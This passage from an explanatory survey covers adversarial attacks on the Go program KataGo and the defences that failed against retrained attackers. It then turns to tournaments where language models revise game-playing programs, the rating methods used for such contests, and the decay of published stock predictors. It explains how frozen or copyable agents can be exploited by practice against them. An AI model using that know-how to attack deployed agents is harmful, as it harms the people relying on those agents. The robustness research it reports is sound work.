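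Another attacker, which had not played any of the intermediate versions, needed less than 5% of that compute to win 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, so the defence made the victim harder to beat. To a human, the new rings differed only subtly from the old ones and were no harder to defend against, but training on the old rings had not taught the network to handle the new ones.

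The third defence used a different type of network, to test whether the original type caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly top human level with enough search and won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it 78% of the time.

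*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. Starting from 24 positions in which a ring was already forming, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. The developers' first patch had done even better against the original attacker but lost to a retrained one.

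Stopping a known attack takes little compute, but finding enough different attacks to train on is hard. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the victim. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, training methods that generalise from fewer examples, and programs that keep updating while an attacker is trying to exploit them. The latest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so today's version may be harder to beat.

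### Whether the weakness is peculiar to Go

The ring is specific to Go, but the same method found different weaknesses in the robots. The victims were all trained through self-play. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They reason that an agent that only meets an opponent with the same habits may never explore the positions that both misjudge. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the failed attacks on four-legged sumo wrestlers suggest that some self-play agents are much harder to exploit than others.

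Both Go teams suggest that population training, or methods from poker and Stratego that aim directly at an equilibrium, might produce more robust agents, but neither team tested this. Ataraxos's strong result against a Stratego expert doesn't settle the question, since human players can miss a weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and amateurs used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program found it.

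*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of game situations in which an agent does badly. It requires no training and isn't tied to a particular kind of agent, so it could be practical in games where training an attacker would take too much compute.

### Practice against a deployed agent

The attack on KataGo needed a great deal of practice against an unchanging target. Anyone can download KataGo and play it in private as often as they like, paying only for the computing. Its developers have also published earlier versions, which gave the attacker weak opponents to start on. A random network would have lost almost every game against the finished program and learned very little.

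Frozen targets are common outside games. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults. Replacing the model periodically gives some protection, because weaknesses differ between versions. As the passing attacker trained against the newest KataGo network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. The ring attack kept working through several updates, but only because the researchers retrained it.

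Once someone has found a weakness, others can exploit it without the same access. The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's moves when it played other programs, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. People did much better with the same idea, and used it against FineArt, whose code isn't public. Keeping an agent private therefore does little to protect it if it resembles one that rivals can study.

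Rivals who can't query an agent may still be able to learn a model of it from its behaviour. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), attackers trained an imitation of the victim on its recorded play and used it to improve their own strategy. They won or drew significantly more often than earlier kinds of attacker. But they got those records by playing against the victim themselves, so they could choose which situations it faced. A rival who only watches sees just the situations that happen to arise, which in Go would almost never include a ring.

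Practice is also more expensive against a trading program. Gleave and colleagues note that a trader can place orders that will appear in a rival program's data but can't alter anyone else's orders. Without a copy of the program to test on, the trader would have to experiment in the market, lose money on every failed attempt, and work out which responses came from the target.

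## Programming tournaments in which language models rewrite their entries

The version of KataGo that lost to the ring attack could not change while its attacker trained. Since late 2025, researchers have run contests in which both sides keep changing. Language models write programs to play a game, and after each round the models see the results and revise their programs. A model can win early rounds just by writing good code, but to stay ahead it also has to work out why it lost and respond to rivals doing the same.

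### How CodeClash works

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, ran tournaments between eight language models. In each tournament, two models compete at one game for 15 rounds, and each round has two phases:

1. In the edit phase, each model changes its own program by typing up to 30 commands into a terminal. It can read the game's documentation, run test games and write notes.
2. In the competition phase, the two programs play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the better one wins the round. The system then copies the records of these games into both models' files.

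The models keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they have saved in their files, and they have no access to each other's code. The experiment ran ten tournaments for each of 28 pairs of models in each of six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

In BattleSnake, snakes try to outlast each other on a grid. In Core War, programs try to crash one another in shared memory. Halite is a contest for territory, RoboCode is a tank duel, and RobotRumble is a battle between teams of robots. The sixth game is no-limit Texas hold'em poker.

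| Model | Overall Elo | Best game | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | Core War, 1,641 | Poker, 1,248 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | Poker, 1,599 | Core War, 1,199 |
| o3 | 1,343 | Halite, 1,576 | Poker, 1,277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,223 | RobotRumble, 1,361 | RoboCode, 1,033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,200 | Poker, 1,429 | Core War, 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,125 | RoboCode, 1,315 | Poker, 978 |
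| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1,004 | Core War, 1,170 | Halite, 824 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | RobotRumble, 1,057 | Halite, 784 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, but its rating was only 29 points above GPT-5's, and each of these ratings is uncertain by about 18 points. The two models' relative performance varies much more from game to game. The ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win about 93% of Core War tournaments against GPT-5 but lose about 88% of poker tournaments.

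Yang and colleagues chose these models because they did well on existing coding tests. In SWE-bench, one of the best known, a model has to fix a reported problem in real software, and the fix is checked by running tests. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmark's "Bash Only" version draws on 2,294 such problems. That version uses the same simple terminal agent as CodeClash, so different tools wouldn't explain a difference in rankings. But it gives each model only one overall score, which can't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 rank in opposite orders in Core War and poker.

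### Whether the models adapted

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won more often as tournaments went on, while GPT-5 won less often. These trends don't show whether either model's programs improved, because win rates would stay the same if both improved equally.

Models rarely recovered after losing a round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss and less than 15% of those that followed five losses in a row. o3 won 65% of all rounds but only 26% of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are unable to reconsider a failing strategy.

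However, much of this drop would appear even if no model changed its program, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent or playing a game that doesn't suit it. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds in seven tournaments out of ten, and 15% in the other three. It wins 71% of rounds overall, but only 25% after one loss and 15% after five. The low comeback rates therefore show that the leader tends to stay ahead, which could mean that neither side adapts or that both adapt equally well.

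The models' behaviour between rounds is better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the edit phases and compared its judgements with those of three people on 100 of the phases. GPT-5 and the people agreed 88 to 94% of the time, depending on the question. Most models often read only the first lines of a game record or calculated only their last win rate. Every model except the two Claude models made edits unsupported by the game records or by tests in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%.

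Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for a loss in more than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, compared with 50% for GPT-5 and about 20% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 still came third overall, so careless revision evidently does little harm when opponents are careless too.

Access to the opponent's code made little difference. In a test in one game, three models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, although it looked at the code in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points. With ten tournaments per pair, changes of this size may be due to chance.

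*RevengeBench* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which a model revises its program over five rounds against a fixed opponent. The model gets the rules alone, the rules plus a reconstruction of the opponent's code, or the rules plus the real code. If the real code doesn't help, the model either can't use knowledge of its opponent or doesn't need it in that game.

### Against programs written by people

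Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's program. Yang and colleagues also ranked 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and had models try to beat them one after another, starting with the weakest. No model beat every program on either list. Most attempts ended because the model lost the last of the seven rounds against an opponent, even though it had not lost a majority of them.

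Newer models do much better. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 games and 1,920 archived programs from a yearly student competition at Tsinghua University. Each model could play up to 128 matches against opponents of its choice and test its program up to 16 times against all of a game's archived programs. Claude Opus 5.5, working through the coding tool Claude Code, reached first place in six games and ranked between 2nd and 15th in the other six, where no model came first. Models mostly did worse in games with longer rules. The two studies used different games and gave the models different amounts of feedback, so the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only a rough measure of progress.

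The team followed one model, GLM-5.3, in more detail. It reached first place in four games, improved with setbacks in five, and levelled off in three. In Dorado, a game of mining and combat, it rose from 41st place to 2nd. One revision, which concentrated upgrades on two heroes, took it from 14th to 3rd. Other revisions dropped it to 43rd and 46th, and it returned to its best version before trying again. These failures didn't hurt its result because only the best version counted, whereas in CodeClash a bad revision can lose the round.

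The archived programs can't respond to a model's changes, and models practise against the same programs that determine their final rank. First place therefore shows only that a model can find a strategy that works against a known set of opponents.

### Fixed metrics and live opponents

In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) directly compared fixed tests with competition. Their agents revised programs for four games: chess, bridge, Texas hold'em and Gomoku (five in a row). They also revised programs for two tasks with fixed metrics. OIBench measures how quickly programs solve algorithm problems, and SWE-Perf measures how much an agent can speed up existing software. After each round, every agent could read the results and the other agents' code.

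To measure improvement in the games, Fu and colleagues scored each version of a program by

G = its average win rate against all agents' programs from all rounds

Each agent's improvement score was the slope of a straight line fitted to its G over four rounds. A slope of +0.05 means the win rate rose by about five percentage points a round. This score avoids the problem with CodeClash's win rates, because a program that has improved should beat older programs even if its current rivals have improved just as much.

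The table averages the published scores over the four games for the six models that Fu and colleagues tested with the same minimal tools.

| Model | Games, first round | OIBench, first round | Games, slope | OIBench, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.32 | +0.026 | +0.040 |
| Qwen3 | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.090 | +0.099 |
| Gemini | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.015 | +0.022 |
| GPT | 0.37 | 0.41 | −0.026 | +0.031 |
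| Doubao | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.065 | +0.041 |
| DeepSeek | 0.06 | 0.10 | +0.005 | −0.029 |

The models rank quite differently on the two kinds of task. Qwen3 started second in the games but declined fastest, while on OIBench it started tied for last and improved fastest. Among the commercial coding tools, which Fu and colleagues tested separately, Gemini CLI had the best first-round score on OIBench (0.63) and the lowest average in the games (0.21). SWE-Perf adds little to the comparison because every model started between 0 and 0.02.

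A good start also didn't predict improvement, partly because an agent that already wins 90% of its games has little room to improve. But in chess, five of the six models got worse, and the sixth started at zero and stayed there. The slopes also include rounds in which an agent failed to produce a working program, so they reflect reliability as well as strategy.

Each of these results comes from a single four-round run. Fu and colleagues repeated the first two rounds four times and found that the order of the agents was fairly stable, but individual scores could change a lot. In Gomoku, Gemini's score rose from 0.23 to 0.79 after a round in which it was given only its own results. When it could also read other agents' code, the score fell to 0.12. Over seven rounds, most of the improvement came early, and most agents then levelled off.

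Agents can also lose their lead when others copy them, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. In hold'em and bridge, the gaps between agents narrowed over the rounds, which Fu and colleagues attribute to weaker agents copying stronger ones. The correlations between round number and the spread of scores were −0.81 and −0.82, but with only four rounds, a correlation that large in either direction would arise by chance almost one time in five. There is more direct evidence of copying in hold'em, where Doubao and DeepSeek abandoned their own approach after the first round and played much like a rival.

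### Learning from rivals' histories

Reading about others' attempts might help a model simply by giving it more examples. To control for this, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared two conditions. In one, five models worked as a group, and each could read the others' past attempts. In the other, a model saw only its own past attempts but made as many as the whole group. The models played the games and did the research themselves instead of writing programs to compete for them.

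On a machine-learning research task, other models' histories made no clear difference. In DrugWars, a trading game, they helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 but hurt Kimi K2.5, which had done best alone. Players in DrugWars trade separately at the same preset prices, so one player's gains don't reduce the others' gains.

In a separate comparison, the average DrugWars score was highest, at 55, when models saw only the previous winner's history. It was 39 with everyone's full history and 28 with no history. DeepSeek did worse with the full history than with none, contrary to the main experiment, so the effects on individual models may not be reliable.

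The models did compete in Splendor, a board game about collecting gems and buying cards. The only gains that passed Pan and colleagues' threshold were against one opponent, Doubao. To find out what DeepSeek had learned, Pan and colleagues had a different model play under Doubao's name, with the history unchanged. DeepSeek's advantage shrank, which suggests that it had learned to beat Doubao in particular, although the paper's abstract describes the competitive gains as general.

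*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) also found little benefit from watching other agents. Groups scored 0.14 and 0.98 percentage points higher than agents learning alone for the two models tested, when both approaches used the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Evolving programs against a growing history

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and the company Sakana AI, provides better evidence that competition can produce general gains. It uses Core War, one of the CodeClash games. The competing programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior can overwrite its rivals' code or scatter instructions through the memory to stop any process that executes them. The last warrior running wins.

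As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed changes, and the researchers used simulated battles to choose which versions to keep. Of the human-written warriors, 283 lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But each evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average. Most had evolved to beat their training opponent without becoming good at Core War in general.

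The main method changes the opponents after each round:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior to do as well as possible in battles that include all the previous winners.
3. Freeze the new winner, add it to the opponents and return to step 2.

This resembles PSRO, but the past winners all fight in the same battle, so there is no need to weight them. Within each round, the search groups warriors into many types by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best warrior of each type. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall, performance fell.

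They ran the method from 96 starting warriors and tested the winners one on one against 317 human warriors not used in training. On average, winners from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of the human warriors. One evolved warrior beat 80.1% of them and drew with another 4.4%. Results improved even when each new warrior faced only the previous winner, but training against up to ten previous winners reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77%.

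These gains can't come from learning the habits of particular test opponents, as DeepSeek apparently did with Doubao. But part of the improvement may come from longer search, because each round builds on the earlier winners. Running the search for just as long against one fixed opponent would show how much of the improvement comes from search length alone.

Warriors from separate runs also grew more alike in their performance against the human opponents, but not in their code. In CodeClash, the programs a model wrote in repeated BattleSnake tournaments became less similar over the rounds, but they may still have played similarly.

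GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and in early experiments larger models did not do significantly better. The search probably accounts for much of the success, since it tested every proposed change in battle, whereas the models in CodeClash often submitted untested code. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to longer game programs of 500 to 1,700 lines. It adds new winners to the pool of opponents and gives more weight to those that are hardest to beat, much as AlphaStar's league did.

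As with KataGo, success against unfamiliar opponents doesn't show that a warrior is hard to exploit. Nobody in the experiment trained an attacker against a finished warrior.

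## Game Arena and the rating of language models by head-to-head play

A tournament produces a table of how each entrant did against every other. The table covers 45 pairings with ten entrants and 1,176 with 49, so organisers usually reduce it to one rating per entrant. Contests in which language models play the games themselves, instead of writing programs to play them, work the same way. Reducing the table to ratings always loses some information, and how much depends on the game and the entrants.

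### From wins and losses to one number

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a rating θ and predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises a player's chance to 64%, a 200-point lead to 76% and a 400-point lead to 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Online gaming platforms adjust ratings a little after every game. Benchmark organisers usually have all the results at once, so they fit the ratings together, choosing values that make each player's expected total score equal its actual total. Statisticians call this fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

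The ratings also predict the results of games between players who have never met. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, the odds are about 3.2 to 1 for A against B and the same for B against C. The formula multiplies these to give odds of 10 to 1 for A against C. That prediction is right if whatever makes A better than B also makes B better than C. It was badly wrong for the novice-level Go program that beat KataGo. No set of ratings can describe three players who beat one another in a circle.

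### A duplicate entry

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, all three average zero and get the same Elo rating. Now someone enters a second copy of A, which draws with the original.

| Agent | Average with three entrants | Average with a second A | Elo with a second A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (each copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1/3 | −92 |
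| C | 0 | +1/3 | +92 |

C now beats two of its three opponents, and B loses to two of its three. Although no agent's play has changed, C's rating is 183 points above B's, which implies that C should win 74% of their games, but B still wins all of them. With ten copies of A in the field, C would average +0.82.

Exact copies are rare in real tournaments, but closely related models are common, because developers release several versions of a model and organisers enter them all. These models don't distort the ranking if the field has a clear hierarchy. The more cyclic the results are, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the more a model's rating depends on which other models were entered.

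### Rating against an equilibrium

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which removes this effect. The method treats the table of results as a game in which two players each pick an agent from the field, and the payoff is how those agents did against each other. An agent's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mixture of this game.

For the original circle, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three get a rating of zero. After the second A enters, the two copies can share A's third in any proportion. Nash averaging always takes the most even equilibrium, so each copy gets one sixth. B loses to the two copies and beats C, and each side has a total weight of one third, so B's rating is still zero. The same calculation gives zero for C.

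The ratings are harder to interpret than Elo's, though. No agent can score above zero against the equilibrium mixture, and every agent with weight in it scores exactly zero, so those agents tie for the top rating. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's rating depends only on its games against that one.

Small errors in measured win rates can also change ratings a lot. Suppose X and Y are almost equally strong, and X beats Z in 90% of games while Y beats Z in 60%. If X wins 51% of its games against Y, X takes all the weight and Z's rating is −0.8. If Y wins 51% instead, Y takes all the weight and Z's rating is −0.2, although Z's results are the same. Telling a 51% win rate from an even match takes about 10,000 games.

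*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a related criticism that, when applied to sets of tasks, the method may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Because the method ignores duplicate tasks, an organiser also can't give an important task extra weight. Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a multidimensional Elo, which adds extra numbers per player to describe circular results, but people can manipulate it too by adding copies of agents.

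Plain Elo may be good enough in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods approached the correct ranking as results came in. Elo was consistently reliable, while a newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on results from Atari games. In the artificial data, however, each task's ranking of the agents was a noisy copy of one true order, so that experiment is weak evidence about fields in which agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

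### How Game Arena works

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won, according to the chess news site Chessdom. The knockout was an exhibition, and the rankings come from an all-play-all tournament, in which every model meets every other under the same conditions, so one unlucky match can't eliminate a strong model. Google said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that each pair would play more than a hundred chess matches, but the most recent full results use 40.

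Those results appear in *Game Arena*, a technical report by Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026). It came out in September but covers models from February, so it omits several newer generations.

In chess, each model plays every other model 20 times as White and 20 times as Black. It receives the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves, and loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move four times in a row. Because the models nearly always chose the Sicilian Defence, a second version starts from 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed the same except that the top two models swapped places. In both versions the models stayed roughly level through the opening, and the gaps between them widened in the middle game, so memorised openings probably didn't determine the ranking.

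The poker tournament uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands per pair of models and 900,000 in all. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair plays 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. The hands are played in runs of 100. Each model can read every earlier hand in the run, including its opponent's hidden cards, and is prompted to depart from equilibrium play when it finds a weakness in its opponent. The models can therefore adapt to each other within a run, but they start afresh in the next one.

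Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who remove one player each night. The other six are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves and vote them out by day. The villagers include a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. Under standard rules, the villagers won 73% of games in which Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts, because the seer could reveal its role immediately and rely on the doctor's protection every night. Rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, lowered their win rate to 57%.

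| Model | Chess, Elo | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Werewolf, Equilibrium Rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | −0.36 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31 |
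| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The chess scale sets the lowest-rated model to zero. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 316 points over o3 implies that it would score about 86% against o3. Each pair played only 40 games, so most ratings are uncertain by 70 to 110 points either way. This leaves the order of the two Gemini models unclear, as well as the order of o3 and GPT-5.2.

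Success in one game did not reliably predict success in another. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, which GPT-5.2 won. Among models that played both games, the rank correlation was 0.62 for chess and Werewolf, 0.21 for poker and Werewolf, and 0.16 for chess and poker, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. These figures are imprecise because each comparison covers only eight to ten models.

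Poker results may carry over better to another form of poker. GPT-5.2 also came first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which tested 17 models at ten-seat tables.

### One weak player in the poker results

Poker is zero-sum, so the poker column adds up to zero. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the four losing models' total losses. It therefore supplied, directly or indirectly, about two thirds of the six winners' profits.

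Grok 4 seems to have benefited most from the mix of opponents. It came third with a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, including a 90% win rate against GPT-5 mini. Adding a second GPT-5 mini would probably lift Grok 4 further, and removing the existing one might drop it several places. GPT-5.2's position is safer because it won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent.

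GPT-5 mini also beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches, although it finished two places and about 80 big blinds per 100 hands behind. Their playing styles may explain this result. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands from the small blind, where the player acts first, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to 44% of such raises, the highest rate in the field. Constant raising works well against players who fold too often but badly against others. The ranking is also based on how much a model wins rather than how often, which may account for part of the difference.

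### The Equilibrium Rating

A model's raw win rate in Werewolf depends partly on which roles it happens to draw. Game Arena's Equilibrium Rating deals with this through an imaginary game with three players:

1. Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a role.
2. The first two are paid according to the difference between their models' win rates in that role.
3. The third is paid the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead, so it favours roles that separate the models.
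4. The rating is a model's average advantage over the models and roles that come up when all three play an equilibrium.

The rules use a correlated equilibrium, in which a common random draw recommends a choice to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. As in Nash averaging, the calculation uses the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, so that the result doesn't depend on a single role. Grok 4's rating of −5.28 means that its win rate averaged about five percentage points below that of the models it was compared with.

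The method comes from *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) by Liu, Gemp and colleagues, who worry that developers chasing Elo ratings will narrow their models' skills. They designed equilibria that stay the same when copies are added to a many-player game. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that earlier extensions of Nash averaging to many-player games don't guarantee this property. In Game Arena, the win rates used in the calculation are averages over all the games a model played, so they still depend on which other models took part. Having many similar models in the pool could shift these averages before the equilibrium calculation begins.

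For the actual Werewolf field, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues got the same order from Elo, two voting methods and the Equilibrium Rating. They also looked for cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, where one model beats another if it wins more of their comparisons. They found none across all 31,472 games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average. Some of the cycles reported in small tournaments may therefore be noise.

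### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, May 2026) is a benchmark based on a contest modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private talk, makes a pitch to the group and votes to eliminate someone. The two finalists then make a last pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

Elo's formula only covers two players, so Murphy used the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each model i a positive skill λᵢ:

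P(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of the skills of all seven players)

With two players, this is Elo's formula in different units, where λ = 10^(θ/400). Before any games, the expected skill of every model is 1. After 999 games with 49 models, the estimated skill was 5.64 for GPT-5.5, 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the top three. Against six opponents of skill 1, GPT-5.5 would win about 48% of games, while a player of skill 1 would win 14%. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is worth about 100 Elo points. The estimate uses only the winner of each game, so it takes many games to become precise. GPT-5.5's true skill could plausibly be between 3.7 and 8.

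The formula assumes that the ratio between two players' chances is the same whoever else is playing. Murphy found reason to doubt this, because in finals between models from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and only 3.7 for Anthropic's, which could be chance. The names were hidden, so perhaps models find a familiar style of argument more persuasive.

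Jurors tend to vote for models from their own company. OpenAI supplied 11 of the 49 models, so its finalists were likely to have more jurors inclined to vote for them than most finalists had. Duplicate entries therefore distort the ratings here even when no group of models beats one another in a circle. Murphy accepts that the preference calls the scoring model into question. However, the preference can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, because all three come from OpenAI.

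### Illegal moves, solo tests and shifting ladders

A model can lose games by breaking the rules, even if its strategy is good. If it wins 60% of the games it finishes but forfeits a quarter of all its games this way, it wins only 45% overall, and its rating falls below that of an opponent it usually outplays. *MindGames* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference where rule-breaking errors distorted the leaderboard in this way.

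Game Arena's chess ratings have the same problem to some degree. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two lowest-rated models, consistently needed more than five retries a game after illegal or badly formatted moves, while the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2. A common mistake was leaving the king in check. In poker, a repeated illegal action becomes a check or a fold. This may partly explain why the Claude models did much better in poker than in chess, although the games also demand different skills.

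Measuring reliability separately from skill requires a second number. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* first estimates the chance that a game ends early through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and then the chance of a win, draw or loss if it doesn't. It applies this method to about 38,000 matches in 30 games. A forfeit is still a loss for someone deploying an agent, but failures to follow the rules may be much easier to fix than poor strategy, so it helps to know which caused a low rating.

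Solo tests can also rank models differently from head-to-head play. In *Orak* (2025), a benchmark built on video games, the small model Minitron-8B ranked first when models played a fighting game against each other, which its solo results would not have predicted. A solo score depends on the challenges built into the game, and a rival model poses different ones.

On a permanent ladder, an agent's rating can change even if the agent doesn't, because its opponents change. The PokéAgent Challenge includes a ladder for Pokémon battles, where the common strategies shift as players find answers to them. The rock-paper-scissors program that always plays paper illustrates how large the effect can be. Its quarter-point average against opponents that favour rock is a score of 62.5%, counting draws as half, which puts it about 89 Elo points above the field. If the field comes to favour scissors just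 as strongly, the program scores 37.5% and drops to about 89 points below the field, a loss of about 177 points.

A rating from such a ladder needs a date, and ratings from different months are comparable only if some agents stay the same throughout. Game Arena faces a similar difficulty because companies retire the old models needed to compare past and present competitors.

### Whether newer models rank higher

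Newer and generally more capable models usually do better in head-to-head play, which indicates that results depend on more than quirks of style. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports a significant improvement in chess from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. Agent Island compares models more broadly, because it includes several generations of models from many companies.

| Family | Rank among 49 models in Agent Island, newest first |
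|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5: 1st; 5.4: 4th; 5.3-Codex: 3rd; 5.2: 2nd |
| Claude Opus | 4.7: 5th; 4.6: 6th; 4.5: 10th |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6: 12th; 4.5: 19th; 3.7: 28th |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 8th; V3.2: 29th; R1-0528: 42nd |
| GLM | 5.1: 9th; 5: 13th |
| Grok | 4.20: 18th; 4: 26th; 3: 31st |
| Kimi | K2.5: 23rd; K2 Thinking: 15th; K2: 45th |

In five of the seven families, newer models always rank above older ones. GPT-5 departs slightly from this order, and the estimates for its neighbouring models overlap. Kimi departs further, with a model built for longer reasoning ranking above its successor. Circles and loyal jurors are unlikely to explain the pattern, since it appears in companies with few entrants.

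Larger models also usually finished above smaller ones from the same developer in Game Arena. Claude Opus 4.5 finished above Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all three games, and so did GPT-5.2 above GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro finished above the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in chess and Werewolf, but not in poker.

General capability therefore carries over to play against other models, but it predicts the order within a model family much better than the order between families. The older o3 came second in poker and was level with GPT-5.2 in chess within the margin of error, while Claude Opus 4.5, released more than six months after o3, was far behind both in chess. Even the top chess model is weak compared with specialised engines such as Stockfish, which Google expects to beat all of these models.

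## Published stock-return predictors and the decay of trading profits

The models in Game Arena don't change between games, so we can learn little from their results about what happens once rivals have learned a winner's strategy. Finance has a much longer record of this. Since the 1970s, economists have published dozens of rules for picking shares that would have beaten the market in the past. Anyone could use a rule once it was published, so comparing its profits before and after publication can serve as a natural experiment.

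Economists call these rules predictors, factors or anomalies. Momentum, for example, ranks shares by how much they have risen over roughly the past year, because recent winners tend to keep outperforming recent losers. Researchers usually measure a predictor's return with a long-short portfolio, formed by buying the highest-ranked fifth of shares and selling short the lowest-ranked fifth. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. The portfolio earns the difference between the two groups' returns, so a general rise in the market largely cancels out.

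### Price impact and capacity

Buying pushes a price up, and selling pushes it down. This price impact makes a strategy less profitable as more money is invested in it, whoever owns the money. For example, a strategy might earn 4% a year on a very small investment, with the return falling by 1 percentage point for every $100 million invested.

| Funds investing $100 million each | Return | Profit per fund | Combined profit |
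|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2 | 2% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 3 | 1% | $1 million | $3 million |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The third fund has a reason to enter because it earns $1 million, even though its entry lowers the combined profit. At $400 million, the strategy has reached its capacity and no fund earns anything. The first fund's return has fallen from 3% to zero, though its program hasn't changed. A backtest would still show 4%, because simulated trades don't move past prices.

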